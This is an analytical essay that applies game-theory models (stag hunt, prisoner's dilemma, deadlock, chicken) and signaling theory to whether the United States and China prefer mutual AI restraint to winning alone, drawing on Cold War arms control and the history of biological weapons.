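# Do the United States and China prefer mutual AI restraint to winning alone?

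## Four games and the ranking that separates them

Most of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time, are in the United States and China. Both governments see AI as a source of wealth and military strength, and both have heard warnings that it could do great harm. Researchers, diplomats and campaigners have proposed that the two countries hold back together on some part of the technology. The proposals range from a narrow rule that no AI system should decide to launch a nuclear weapon to a halt on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all tasks.

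Whether a deal on mutual AI restraint could last depends partly on which outcome each government prefers. If a government prefers mutual restraint to winning outright, its main worry is that the other side will cheat, and good enough ways of checking for cheating may resolve that worry. If it would rather win, checking on the other side is not enough, because it has a reason to break the deal itself.

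Political scientists studied this problem during the Cold War, mostly with nuclear arms in mind. They used a few small games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Two governments, four outcomes

Each game has two governments, A and B, which either hold back or race in a single activity, such as training AI models above an agreed size. Their choices lead to one of four outcomes. A's payoff is how much it values an outcome, and game theorists use a letter for each of the four payoffs. R is A's payoff from mutual restraint, when both hold back. T is its payoff from a unilateral lead, when A races, B holds back, and A wins. P is its payoff when both race, and S is its payoff when it holds back while B races. B's own payoffs use the same letters. Each cell in the tables here lists A's payoff first.

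| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | R, R | S, T |
| A races | T, S | P, P |

A payoff covers everything the government cares about, including security, money, prestige, and the chance of an accident. A ranking of payoffs holds only for a specific activity. A government could rank R first for AI in nuclear launch decisions and T first for commercial chatbots, so whether Beijing "prefers restraint" depends on the activity and on how far the restraint would go.

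To predict what the two sides will do, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. The four games below all use the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 0, and differ only in which outcome gets which number.

**Prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S).** Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) tells the story behind the name. The authorities hold two suspects in a major crime but can prove only a minor one. If both keep quiet, both get a light sentence. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate one.

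| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 2, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

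**Stag hunt (R > T ≥ P > S).** In Rousseau's parable, hunters who stay at their posts trap a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, he eats a little and the others get nothing. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the parable to arms. Trapping the stag stands for disarmament, and everyone chasing rabbits stands for an arms competition with a high risk of war.

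| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A now gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing. If B races, A still does better by racing, which gets 2 rather than 0. That gives two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. In this game, both governments prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome but may still fail to reach it. Jervis points out that a hunter can doubt a companion who wants exactly what he wants, because the companion may not understand the situation, may chase a rabbit on impulse, or may distrust another member of the party. Voicing this doubt makes things worse, because the others then expect the doubter to leave.

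Cooperation is harder for states than for the hunters because leaders cannot bind their successors, and because much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. The second problem is the "security dilemma" of Jervis's title. Britain, for example, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also threaten every country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies.

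**Deadlock (T > P > R > S).** Here a government likes even an open race better than mutual restraint.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both racing is again the only equilibrium, but this time both governments prefer it to the truce. Each gets 3 from the race and would get 2 from the truce. Oye writes that if the Soviet Union and the United States both preferred arms racing to arms control, conflict between them was inevitable. Crediting the political scientist Harrison Wagner, he advises analysts who see two states in conflict to consider deadlock before asking why the states failed to realize a common interest. He compares this to teaching medical students that hoofbeats usually mean a horse and not a zebra.

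**Chicken (T > R > S > P).** Two drivers speed toward each other down the middle of a road. A driver who swerves looks like a coward, but if neither swerves, they crash.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

In chicken, A wants to race if B will hold back, and to hold back if B will race. There are two equilibria in which one government races and the other gives way. A third, in which each side chooses at random, exists both here and in the stag hunt. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, set chicken aside as a model of arms races because they consider it highly unstable and unrealistic when both sides keep building. If each side would rather give way than face disaster, it makes little sense for a disastrous race to last for years. The objection is weaker if any disaster would come only at the end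 of the race. Two governments could then keep racing for a long time, each expecting the other to give way later.

### The comparison that matters

| Game | R against T | R against P | P against S | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | R > T | R > P | P > S | Both hold back, or both race |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R | R > P | P > S | Both race |
| Deadlock | T > R | P > R | P > S | Both race |
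| Chicken | T > R | R > P | S > P | One races, the other holds back |

Comparing R with T separates the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma. Comparing R with P separates the prisoner's dilemma from deadlock.

People who argue for restraint often say that nobody wins an arms race. They usually show that a race leaves both sides worse off than a truce would (R > P). This rules out deadlock but not the prisoner's dilemma or chicken, which also have R > P. To establish a stag hunt, they would have to show that R > T, meaning that the government in question would choose shared restraint over a clear win while its rival holds back. That is a lot to expect of a great power, and few people who argue for cooperation try to show it.

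In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) argue that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race, because countries gain more by cooperating than by working alone. They say cooperating countries avoid dangerous misjudgments and profit from trade. But "working alone" covers two outcomes, one in which the rival also works alone and one in which the rival holds back. The difference doesn't matter in the parable, where a hunter who leaves catches a rabbit whether or not the others stay. In an AI race, a country working alone might gain far more if its rival holds back. Babic and Wong also argue that one country's use of an AI model does not use the model up, so the contest is not over something that only one side can have. If so, T is smaller than talk of a race implies, but it may still not be smaller than R. The cooperation they have in mind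 is also trade and common rules, rather than an agreement to stop building anything.

Official analysis can also omit the comparison between R and T. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British memo in which W. G. Nicholson weighed building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. If Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel, and Britain would have spent heavily to be no better off than before. Nicholson favored building. He never considered that neither side might build, an omission that Jervis thought strongly biased the analysis. Nicholson established that P > S and all but conceded that R > P, since Britain would keep its money if neither side built. We can't tell from the memo how R compared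 with T for the British Empire.

Warnings about how terrible a race would be have a related limit, because they only lower P. If P falls below S, as Jervis explains, a prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken, and each side tries to convince the other that it will never swerve. A prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt only if T falls below R or R rises above T. The argument for that has to be different, either that the winner would suffer too, perhaps because it could not control what it had built, or that the lead would bring little of value. Anyone who assigns payoffs to an AI race, or calls it a stag hunt, has to take a position on whether T is lower than R.

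### How much trust a stag hunt needs

A government with the stag-hunt ranking still has to guess what its rival will do. Let p be the chance, in A's estimation, that B holds back. On average, holding back is then worth

pR + (1 − p)S

to A, and racing is worth

pT + (1 − p)P.

Holding back is worth more when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

On the left is what A gains by matching a partner who keeps faith, weighted by the chance that B is such a partner. On the right is what A loses by holding back against a partner who races, weighted by the chance of that. Solving for p gives the trust threshold:

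p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or two thirds. A government that is 80 percent sure its rival will hold back expects 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. At 50 percent, it expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even though it still most wants mutual restraint.

The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If being cheated is less of a disaster, so that S rises from 0 to 1, a government needs only a 50 percent chance that its rival will hold back. If being cheated is ruinous, say S = −18, it needs about 95 percent. Jervis gives the example of a hunter who will starve if he does not eat today, and who may well go after the rabbit even if he loves venison and trusts his companions. Jervis also cites the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, which was basically about S. People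 who agreed that mutual restraint was the best outcome could still disagree about how bad a Soviet lead would be. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive one. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain."

The threshold also rises as T approaches R. If T is 3.9 and the other payoffs in the original example stay the same, the threshold is again about 95 percent. A government that only slightly prefers mutual restraint to winning alone will therefore usually act as though it preferred to win. In a stag hunt where the partner's restraint is in doubt, the distances between the payoffs can decide whether a government races. Oye holds that, in theory, only the order of the payoffs matters in a game played once. That is right for the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the rival does,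 but it seems to be wrong for this kind of stag hunt.

Baliga and Sjöström, in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, sort players along these lines. A "normal" type arms only when almost sure that the opponent will arm, so its trust threshold is low. A "fairly tough" type does what it thinks the opponent is most likely to do, so its threshold is about one half. This type has the most to gain from learning what the opponent intends.

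In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust makes holding back the better choice. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, even if A is certain that B will hold back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. Since R − T is −1, holding back beats racing only if −p > 2(1 − p), where p is the probability that B holds back. That would require p to be greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. The same holds in Deadlock, where A also does better by racing even if B is certain to hold back.

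In chicken, trust has the opposite effect. With the payoffs in the chicken table, A does better to race if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to hold back, and better to hold back if it thinks the chance is lower. So a believable promise of restraint from Beijing would make Washington more willing to hold back if it has stag-hunt preferences, but more willing to race if it has chicken preferences.

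### What kind of deal each ranking allows

If both governments are in a stag hunt, each needs assurance that the other will cooperate. Jervis recommends inspection, which relieves immediate worries and gives warning of trouble. He also recommends breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before it risks much. A state can also make its rival less vulnerable. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would both be better off if the Soviets protected their missiles against attack, because a less frightened Soviet Union would be less dangerous. Once each side is sure enough that the other will cooperate, the deal needs no penalties, since neither wants to break it.

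Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement or some other change to the payoffs. Suppose a treaty imposes a penalty of 2 on a government that races while its partner holds back. T falls from 4 to 2, which makes R the best outcome and turns the game into a stag hunt. Enforcement also requires verification, because cheating must be detected before it can be punished. A government can also lower its own T on purpose. Oye gives the example of stationing troops on an ally's troubled frontier, where they serve as hostages to the promise to defend the ally. But a state that restricts itself this way often exposes itself to exploitation by the other side.

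Repetition can deter cheating, as a penalty would. If the same prisoner's dilemma recurs with no known last round, a government has to weigh what it gains by cheating now against the cooperation it will lose later. Suppose that one act of cheating ends the deal for good. Cooperating then yields 3 in every round, while cheating yields 4 once and 2 in every round after that. Cooperating is better for any government that values each round more than half as much as the one before it.

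The threat of retaliation works only if each round leaves the game more or less as it was. Oye contrasts military budgets, where next year's choices look much like this year's, with a surprise attack, which changes the choices that follow. Whether an AI race is more like the budgets or the attack depends on how long a lead lasts. If the rival catches up within months, the rounds repeat and retaliation is possible, but if the first government to get superintelligence wins for good, there is no later round in which to punish it. The two sides also have to agree on what counts as cheating, and Washington and Moscow never agreed on what would violate détente.

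In deadlock, no deal is possible on the activity in question. Better monitoring would not help, because at least one government would reject the bargain even if its rival were certain to keep it. Either something has to change what that government wants (a new leader, a bad accident, a steep rise in the cost of racing), or the negotiators have to find a different activity on which it ranks the outcomes differently.

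In chicken, mutual restraint is each side's second choice and better than a crash, so the two sides have something to bargain over. Each is also tempted to hold out and make the other swerve. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a deal would need penalties because T ranks above R.

### When the two governments rank the outcomes differently

Washington and Beijing may rank the outcomes differently. Downs and colleagues used names like "prisoner's dilemma" for one side's preferences and built each game from a pair of them. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke (1987) add that an arms race requires only that each side prefer mutual escalation to disarming alone (P > S), and that the two sides may be playing different games. Three of the four rankings meet that condition, so we can infer little about what either side wants from the fact that they are racing.

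If A has the stag-hunt ranking and B has the prisoner's dilemma ranking, B races whatever A does. A foresees this, so both race. Inspecting B more closely will not help, because A is right to expect B to race, but a penalty on B for racing could be enough to prevent the race. If A has the chicken ranking instead, B races and A gives way.

If even one side is in deadlock, Oye notes, no bargain can leave both better off. Outsiders may not notice the deadlock for a long time. In May 1955 Soviet and American negotiators were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, and the talks then failed. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concluded from declassified American documents that the United States had not favored an agreement at the time. The game was therefore deadlock, though it looked like a prisoner's dilemma in which two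 sides failed to secure a common interest. He also objects to treating a government as a single mind with a single ranking, since domestic pressures for arming shape what it will accept.

A government's belief about its rival's ranking can matter as much as the ranking itself. Suppose that both governments are in the stag hunt with a threshold of two thirds, but Beijing thinks there is an even chance that Washington has the prisoner's dilemma ranking. Washington would race if it had that ranking, so Beijing can put the chance of American restraint at no more than one half. That is below the threshold, so Beijing races. This gives Washington more reason to doubt that Beijing wanted mutual restraint, even though both governments did.

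## How to infer a government's ranking from its conduct

Rivals and scholars cannot see how a government ranks the four outcomes, so they have to infer its ranking from what it says and does. Whether it is racing or holding back is weaker evidence of that ranking than one might expect.

### Why racing and restraint reveal so little

A government with the prisoner's dilemma or deadlock ranking would race, and so would one with the stag-hunt ranking if it trusted its rival too little. To rule out the stag hunt, an observer would have to learn that the government raced even though it was confident its rival would show restraint. A government's confidence in its rival's restraint is about as hard to observe as its preferences.

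Laboratory experimenters know the players' rankings because they set the payments. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) reports an experiment in which 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, played a two-round game in random pairs. In the second round, players with stag-hunt payments earned $1 when both cooperated, 67 cents for defecting against a cooperator, 33 cents when both defected, and nothing for cooperating with a defector. Players with prisoner's dilemma payments instead earned 67 cents when both cooperated and $1 for defecting against a cooperator. Players knew their own payments but only the chance that their partner had stag-hunt payments. When that chance was one in three, pairs of stag-hunt players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at first-round stakes well suited to building trust. Anyone judging these players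 by their moves would have mistaken many of them for players who preferred winning alone to mutual cooperation.

Restraint is ambiguous for a different reason. When the game repeats, a patient government with the prisoner's dilemma ranking, which would rather win alone, may still keep to a deal for decades because it fears losing later cooperation. Its record will look exactly like that of a trusting government in a stag hunt. The two will behave differently only when retaliation stops mattering, either because the rival can no longer detect cheating or because one side expects the next round to be the last. Years of restraint on minor AI matters would therefore be weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought the next step would decide the contest.

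Weakness can produce restraint too. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that a rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, because hostile conduct could provoke stronger states into stopping its rise. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which worked within American-led institutions and had shown little sign of wanting to overturn them. China would have behaved this way even if it did want to overturn them, because cooperation let it avoid containment and keep its economy growing. A state's conduct reveals more about its aims at the peak of its power, when it faces the fewest constraints.

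### Three ways to establish a preference

Frieden (1999), in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, separates preferences, which rank outcomes, from strategies, which are means of getting them. In his example, a firm prefers a quota on foreign goods to a tariff, and a tariff to no protection. The government mildly dislikes tariffs and would reject a quota outright, so the firm asks for a tariff and gets it. An onlooker might wrongly conclude that both prefer tariffs, when the firm wanted a quota and the government wanted free trade. Similarly, a government that proposes an AI agreement with weak inspections may want strong ones but believe that its rival would never accept them.

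Frieden describes three ways to establish what an actor wants, the easiest of which is to assume it. Economists assume that firms pursue profit, and this mostly works because firms are alike and markets are narrow. States differ more and want many things at once. Frieden allows that an assumption can be plausible on a narrow question. In a nuclear crisis, for instance, both sides probably prefer victory without war to victory with war, and either to defeat. But he adds that calling a ranking reasonable only hides the argument for it.

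Another way to infer a government's ranking is to observe what it says and does. But conduct reflects both what a government wants and what it expects others to do. A scholar who took German leaders' peace offers in the 1930s at face value would conclude, as some British and French policymakers did, that Germany was content with the status quo. Conversely, a country that wants to compromise over territory may talk tough because it thinks toughness will bring a settlement. Frieden also warns against circular arguments, such as inferring from American bargaining with Japan that the United States wants free trade, and then explaining the bargaining by that same preference. A circular argument about AI would be that China is building quickly because it wants to win, and that we know it wants to win because it is building quickly.

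Frieden himself favors deduction, which derives a preference from a theory and from facts about the actor that are easier to check. For example, one theory might be that less profitable firms want more protection from imports. He concedes that few theories yield the preferences of a whole nation, so analysts usually have to start with the interests of firms, groups and individuals and then explain how these combine into a policy.

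To deduce whether T is above R for AI, an analyst must first know how much a lead would be worth and whether the winner could control what it had built. Experts disagree about both. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether AI could give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way by every kind of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They find it far from clear that such an advantage is possible, partly because the leading country would have to shield itself from nuclear retaliation, but they add that foreign governments may fear it anyway. Because a government's ranking depends on what its leaders believe about the technology, an analyst who assessed the technology correctly could still misjudge the ranking.

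That leaves observation, which is more useful in situations where governments with different rankings would act differently.

### How far one act should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, makes this precise. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the act if the government has the stag-hunt ranking ÷ chance of the act if it does not).

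Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a government has the stag-hunt ranking on some AI activity. The government then announces that humanity would be best served if everyone held back. The analyst reckons that 90 percent of stag-hunt governments would say this, and 80 percent of the others. The new estimate is

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.27 / 0.83,

or about 33 percent. Now suppose that the government, while leading, instead offers to halt the activity under inspection. If 40 percent of stag-hunt governments would do that and only 5 percent of the others, the estimate rises to 0.12 / 0.155, about 77 percent. All of these percentages are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

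| Conduct | Stag-hunt governments that would do it | Other governments that would do it | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that mutual restraint is best | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| Offers an inspected halt while leading | 40% | 5% | 77% |
| Makes no such offer while leading | 60% | 95% | 21% |
| Offers the same halt while trailing | 40% | 30% | 36% |

The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the two percentages. An act can be rare among stag-hunt governments and still be strong evidence of a stag-hunt ranking if it is much rarer among the others. Silence is weaker evidence than an offer because most governments of either kind stay silent. The last row allows for a government that would like to win but expects to lose. Such a government has reason to want a halt, so its offer is weaker evidence that it would stop if it were ahead.

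A government that has settled on a position will repeat it at every summit, so its statements are not independent, and the tenth adds almost no new evidence. Ten statements like the one in the first row would raise the estimate to 58 percent if they were independent, so repeated statements should raise it by less.

### What a signal costs, and to whom

Statements alone barely change the estimate because a government that would rather win can say the same things without losing anything. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal credible. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, typically through punishment by their own public. They can also sink costs, which means accepting a loss at the outset, as when they mobilize troops.

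Yoder argues that tied hands work well for threats and badly for promises of restraint, even though they seem the better option for an honest government, which never incurs the penalty. A leader who backs down from a threat looks weak to voters, but one who breaks a promise to hold back may look strong. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all, though Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment in which the punishment was strong enough to make assurances credible. If an American president broke a pledge to Beijing and the United States won the AI race as a result, it is hard to see who at home would punish the president.

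In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, applied a longer list to AI. CSET added installment costs, which a government bears later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it bears at the start but can offset through its later conduct.

| Signal | When the government pays | Can its later conduct reduce the cost? | CSET's examples from AI |
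|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, by keeping its word | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers |
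| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes, by earning it back | Investment in more interpretable models, work on standards, alternative designs |

CSET's examples serve its general purpose of helping governments avoid misreading each other, but most are weak evidence of whether a government prefers mutual restraint (R) to winning alone (T). A signal distinguishes between governments only if it is a greater burden for those that would rather win. Testing facilities and interpretable models are useful to a government that is trying to win, so it would fund them anyway. A vote commits a government only if somebody will punish it for acting against the vote. Chip accounting is the most promising item on the list, because a government that let a rival check its chips would find it harder to race in secret.

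Patell and Guest look at a harder case, in which the United States already has an overwhelming AI lead and promises not to use it to threaten other states' survival. Sunk costs don't make this promise credible, because a government that secretly means to use the lead gains even more than an honest one from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready, so it would accept at least as large a sunk cost to look harmless. Reducible costs work somewhat better. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke the promise. But the assets would have to be worth more than what it would gain by breaking the promise, and if AI made the winner vastly richer, a sum that looks enormous today might look trivial by then.

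Reassurance is difficult, but Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that it can work between trustworthy players if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players will. In a two-round version of Kydd's model, the players play first for small stakes and then for large ones. The payments in Yoder and Haynes's experiment illustrate how this works. Suppose the first-round payments are α times the second-round payments, and there is a one-in-three chance that the partner is a stag-hunt player.

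A player who would rather win can cooperate in the first round to look trustworthy. This costs α/3 of a dollar, whatever the partner does. If the partner is a stag-hunt player, which has a one-in-three chance, the trick raises the player's second-round payoff from 33 cents to $1. The average gain is 2/9 of a dollar, so the trick pays only when α is below 2/3.

A stag-hunt player who cooperates in the first round gains α/3 if the partner is the same type and loses α/3 if not, an average loss of α/9. In return, the player has a one-in-three chance of earning $1 rather than 33 cents in the second round, which is again worth 2/9 of a dollar on average. Cooperating is therefore worth the risk as long as α is below 2.

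Between 2/3 and 2, only stag-hunt players cooperate in the first round, so cooperating identifies them. Below that range, players who want to win also cooperate often enough that cooperation no longer reliably identifies stag-hunt players, and above it no player risks cooperating. This limits how far governments can usefully follow Jervis's advice to break a large bargain into many small ones. If the steps are too small, keeping them doesn't show that a government will keep the large one, because a government that plans to cheat on the large step will keep its word on the small ones too.

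In the laboratory, the pattern held but was weaker than in the model. Stag-hunt players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. If there were equal numbers of each type, then at the lowest stakes a stag-hunt player was less than one and a half times as likely to cooperate as a player who would rather win. At the highest stakes, a stag-hunt player was between five and six times as likely to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes had designed the experiment to favor success. The model predicted that stag-hunt pairs would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, but they cooperated far less. Students playing for a dollar are a loose guide to governments, but a government has much more to lose and could easily be warier.

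### Conduct that would tell the rankings apart

The most direct way to test whether a government prefers R to T is to see whether it holds back when it is ahead and confident that its rival is holding back, since it could then have T. But it may also hold back because it fears retaliation in a later round, which is less likely if its lead would last, or because it thinks the activity is worth little. The test therefore works best on activities that the government's own military or industry plainly wants, though the conditions for it are rare.

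Offers of verifiable mutual restraint are easier to find but harder to interpret. A government with the prisoner's dilemma ranking prefers mutual restraint to an open race (R > P), so it would also want the deal if inspection made secret racing impossible. Such an offer is therefore good evidence against deadlock (P > R). It helps show whether a government prefers mutual restraint to winning alone (R > T) mainly when that government leads, since a leader expects to win an open race and would be giving that up. The terms also matter, because a freeze at current levels preserves the leader's lead, while equal limits give some of it away. An offer that the rival is sure to refuse is no stronger evidence than a speech, since the government making it gives up nothing.

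Refusal also has several explanations. A government in deadlock refuses any workable deal, while a stag-hunt government may refuse because it doubts the inspections would catch a cheat, the same fear that makes it race. Watching how a government responds when the other side meets its stated conditions helps distinguish the two. If it then signs, the conditions were real, but if it adds new ones, deadlock becomes more likely, as in the disarmament talks of 1955.

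A government's spending on verification is evidence that it prefers mutual restraint if the spending would open its own laboratories to its rival. Research on better ways to look inside foreign data centers is weak evidence, because a government that wants to win would want those too. Suppose the United States promised to build only AI systems that could not threaten other states. According to Patell and Guest, a rival would have to confirm that the American systems it knows about are as harmless as promised and that there are no powerful ones hidden from it. The tools for the first task are still immature, and the second might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country. A government bent on winning would have every reason to avoid paying to develop both kinds of tools and trying them on itself.

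Accepting intrusive inspection is even stronger evidence that a government prefers mutual restraint, because the government exposes itself before it knows whether the deal will hold. Refusing inspection is weaker evidence against that preference. Inspectors checking for cheating could also learn how to build better models, so an honest government might turn them away to protect its secrets.

### A check against the record: biological weapons

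Biological weapons can test this method because declassified papers and defectors later revealed much of what outsiders could not see. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work to defensive research, without any Soviet promise in return. The Pentagon then drew up plans to destroy its stocks, which included more than 200 pounds of anthrax. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned possession of the weapons but did not provide for routine inspections.

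A Soviet analyst applying the method to Nixon's decision would have seen the United States make a sacrifice by giving up weapons it already had. But the analyst would also have had reasons for doubt, because no outsider could check that the weapons were destroyed, and the defensive program still allowed room to study offensive uses.

*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (National Security Archive, 2001) indicates that the U.S. renunciation of biological weapons was sincere and had little to do with trust. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing public criticism. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, gave his former colleague Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use. Nixon wanted credit as a peacemaker. None of these reasons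 depended on Soviet restraint. For this weapon, the United States seems to have preferred restraint regardless of what the Soviet Union did (R > T and S > P), a ranking found in none of the four games.

The decision to give up biological weapons did not show a general American preference for restraint. Kissinger's memorandum recording it, *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program* (1969), also records the decision to keep a chemical arsenal to deter chemical attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. The same president, after the same review, ranked the outcomes differently for the two kinds of weapon. An AI agreement that gave up something neither military much wanted could be misread in the same way.

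The Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 is an easier case for the method. A government that means to cheat gives up almost nothing by signing a ban without inspections, so the signature should barely have changed Western estimates of Soviet preferences. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after signing and ran much of it through Biopreparat, an organization with a civilian cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk in the deadliest accident of any Cold War biological weapons program. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

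Defectors and archives revealed what the Soviet Union did, but its ranking is still less certain. Soviet leaders preferred a unilateral lead if they continued their biological weapons program believing that the Americans had stopped. If they thought the Americans were cheating too, they could have been in a stag hunt, preferring mutual restraint but not trusting the other side to keep to it. According to the National Security Archive, they did suspect American cheating. In 1964 the retired head of the American program claimed that spraying bacteria over the Soviet Union could halt an invasion of Western Europe, and continuing American defensive research looked ambiguous from Moscow. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of anthrax, smallpox and other agents despite Nixon's ban. The Archive suggests that such revelations helped to motivate the Soviet program,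 though those of 1975 came too late to have started it.

Soviet negotiators resisted inspections for most of the Cold War. This counts against the view that their government wanted mutual restraint and feared cheating, since such a government should have pressed for inspections. But resistance to inspection is imperfect evidence, because a government can have other reasons for it. In July 2001, more than thirty years after the United States had renounced biological weapons, the Bush administration rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring to the Biological Weapons Convention. It doubted that the monitoring would catch violators and worried about exposing defensive research and companies' secrets.

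### Whose ranking?

The same government issued Nixon's ban and kept the CIA's hidden stock, so Evangelista's objection to treating a state as a single mind applies here. It also applies to AI, because ministries, armed forces and companies want different things at any one time, and the people in charge change.

Companies complicate this inference most in the United States, where private firms build the leading models. CSET notes that these firms' interests may conflict with those of the country they are based in, so a company's decision to race may be weak evidence of the president's ranking. Rivals may not distinguish between the company and the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers saw AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google-owned DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. A company's actions can therefore undo its government's sincere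 reassurance.

Changes of leadership weaken even a good signal. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. Most signaling models assume that a government's preferences stay fixed, but real preferences change with elections, and the same leaders may want more once more is within reach. In the earlier example, an inspected offer raised the estimated chance that the government has the stag-hunt ranking to 77 percent. If nothing is known about the government's successor, the estimate for a new administration goes back to 30 percent. With an even chance that a new administration will take over before the deal matters, the estimate for whoever is then in charge is the average of the two, or about 54 percent.

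Frieden treats preferences as fixed for one round of interaction and a change of government as the start of a new game. On that view, a ranking describes what particular decision-makers would choose on a particular activity. A claim about one administration and one kind of AI model is then specific enough to test, unlike "the United States prefers to win." Splits inside a government can also supply evidence. Overruling a powerful ministry in order to hold back hurts a leader politically, and a leader who only wanted to appear restrained would have little reason to accept that harm.

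The objection also affects which acts deserve the most weight. An American president can revoke a predecessor's executive order in a day. Repealing a statute takes a vote in Congress, and shutting down an inspection system would alert the rival at once.

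## What formal models of an AI race assume and conclude

Formal models are one way to make the kind of deduction that Frieden recommends. A modeller assumes how much a lead would be worth and how dangerous the technology is, then works out how a government with those beliefs would rank the outcomes. Several recent models do this for a race between the United States and China. Some result in a prisoner's dilemma and others in a stag hunt. Much of the difference comes from what they assume about the chance that the winner could not control what it had built.

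### When the winner might lose control

The calculation is easiest to follow in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher. Two governments each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, nothing changes and each gets 0. If only one builds, it wins. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first system to arrive can stop any later one. With probability q, the winner loses control of its system, a catastrophe that costs both governments D. If it keeps control, it gains W and the loser loses the same amount. The payoffs are then

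R = 0

T = (1 − q)W − qD

P = −qD

S = −(1 − q)W − qD.

P contains no W because a government in an open race is as likely to lose that amount as to gain it. The government prefers mutual restraint to winning alone when T is below 0, which happens when

q > W / (W + D).

Suppose that winning safely is worth 10 and losing control costs 90. The break-even chance is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10 percent.

| Chance of losing control (q) | R | T | P | S | Game | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
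|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 12% | 0 | −2 | −10.8 | −19.6 | Stag hunt | 81% |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 50% | 0 | −40 | −45 | −50 | Stag hunt | 11% |

The last column gives the trust threshold for a stag hunt, which in this model is (1 − q)W / qD. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 12 percent would rather nobody built superintelligence, which makes a deal possible, but it will still build unless it is at least 81 percent sure that its rival will not.

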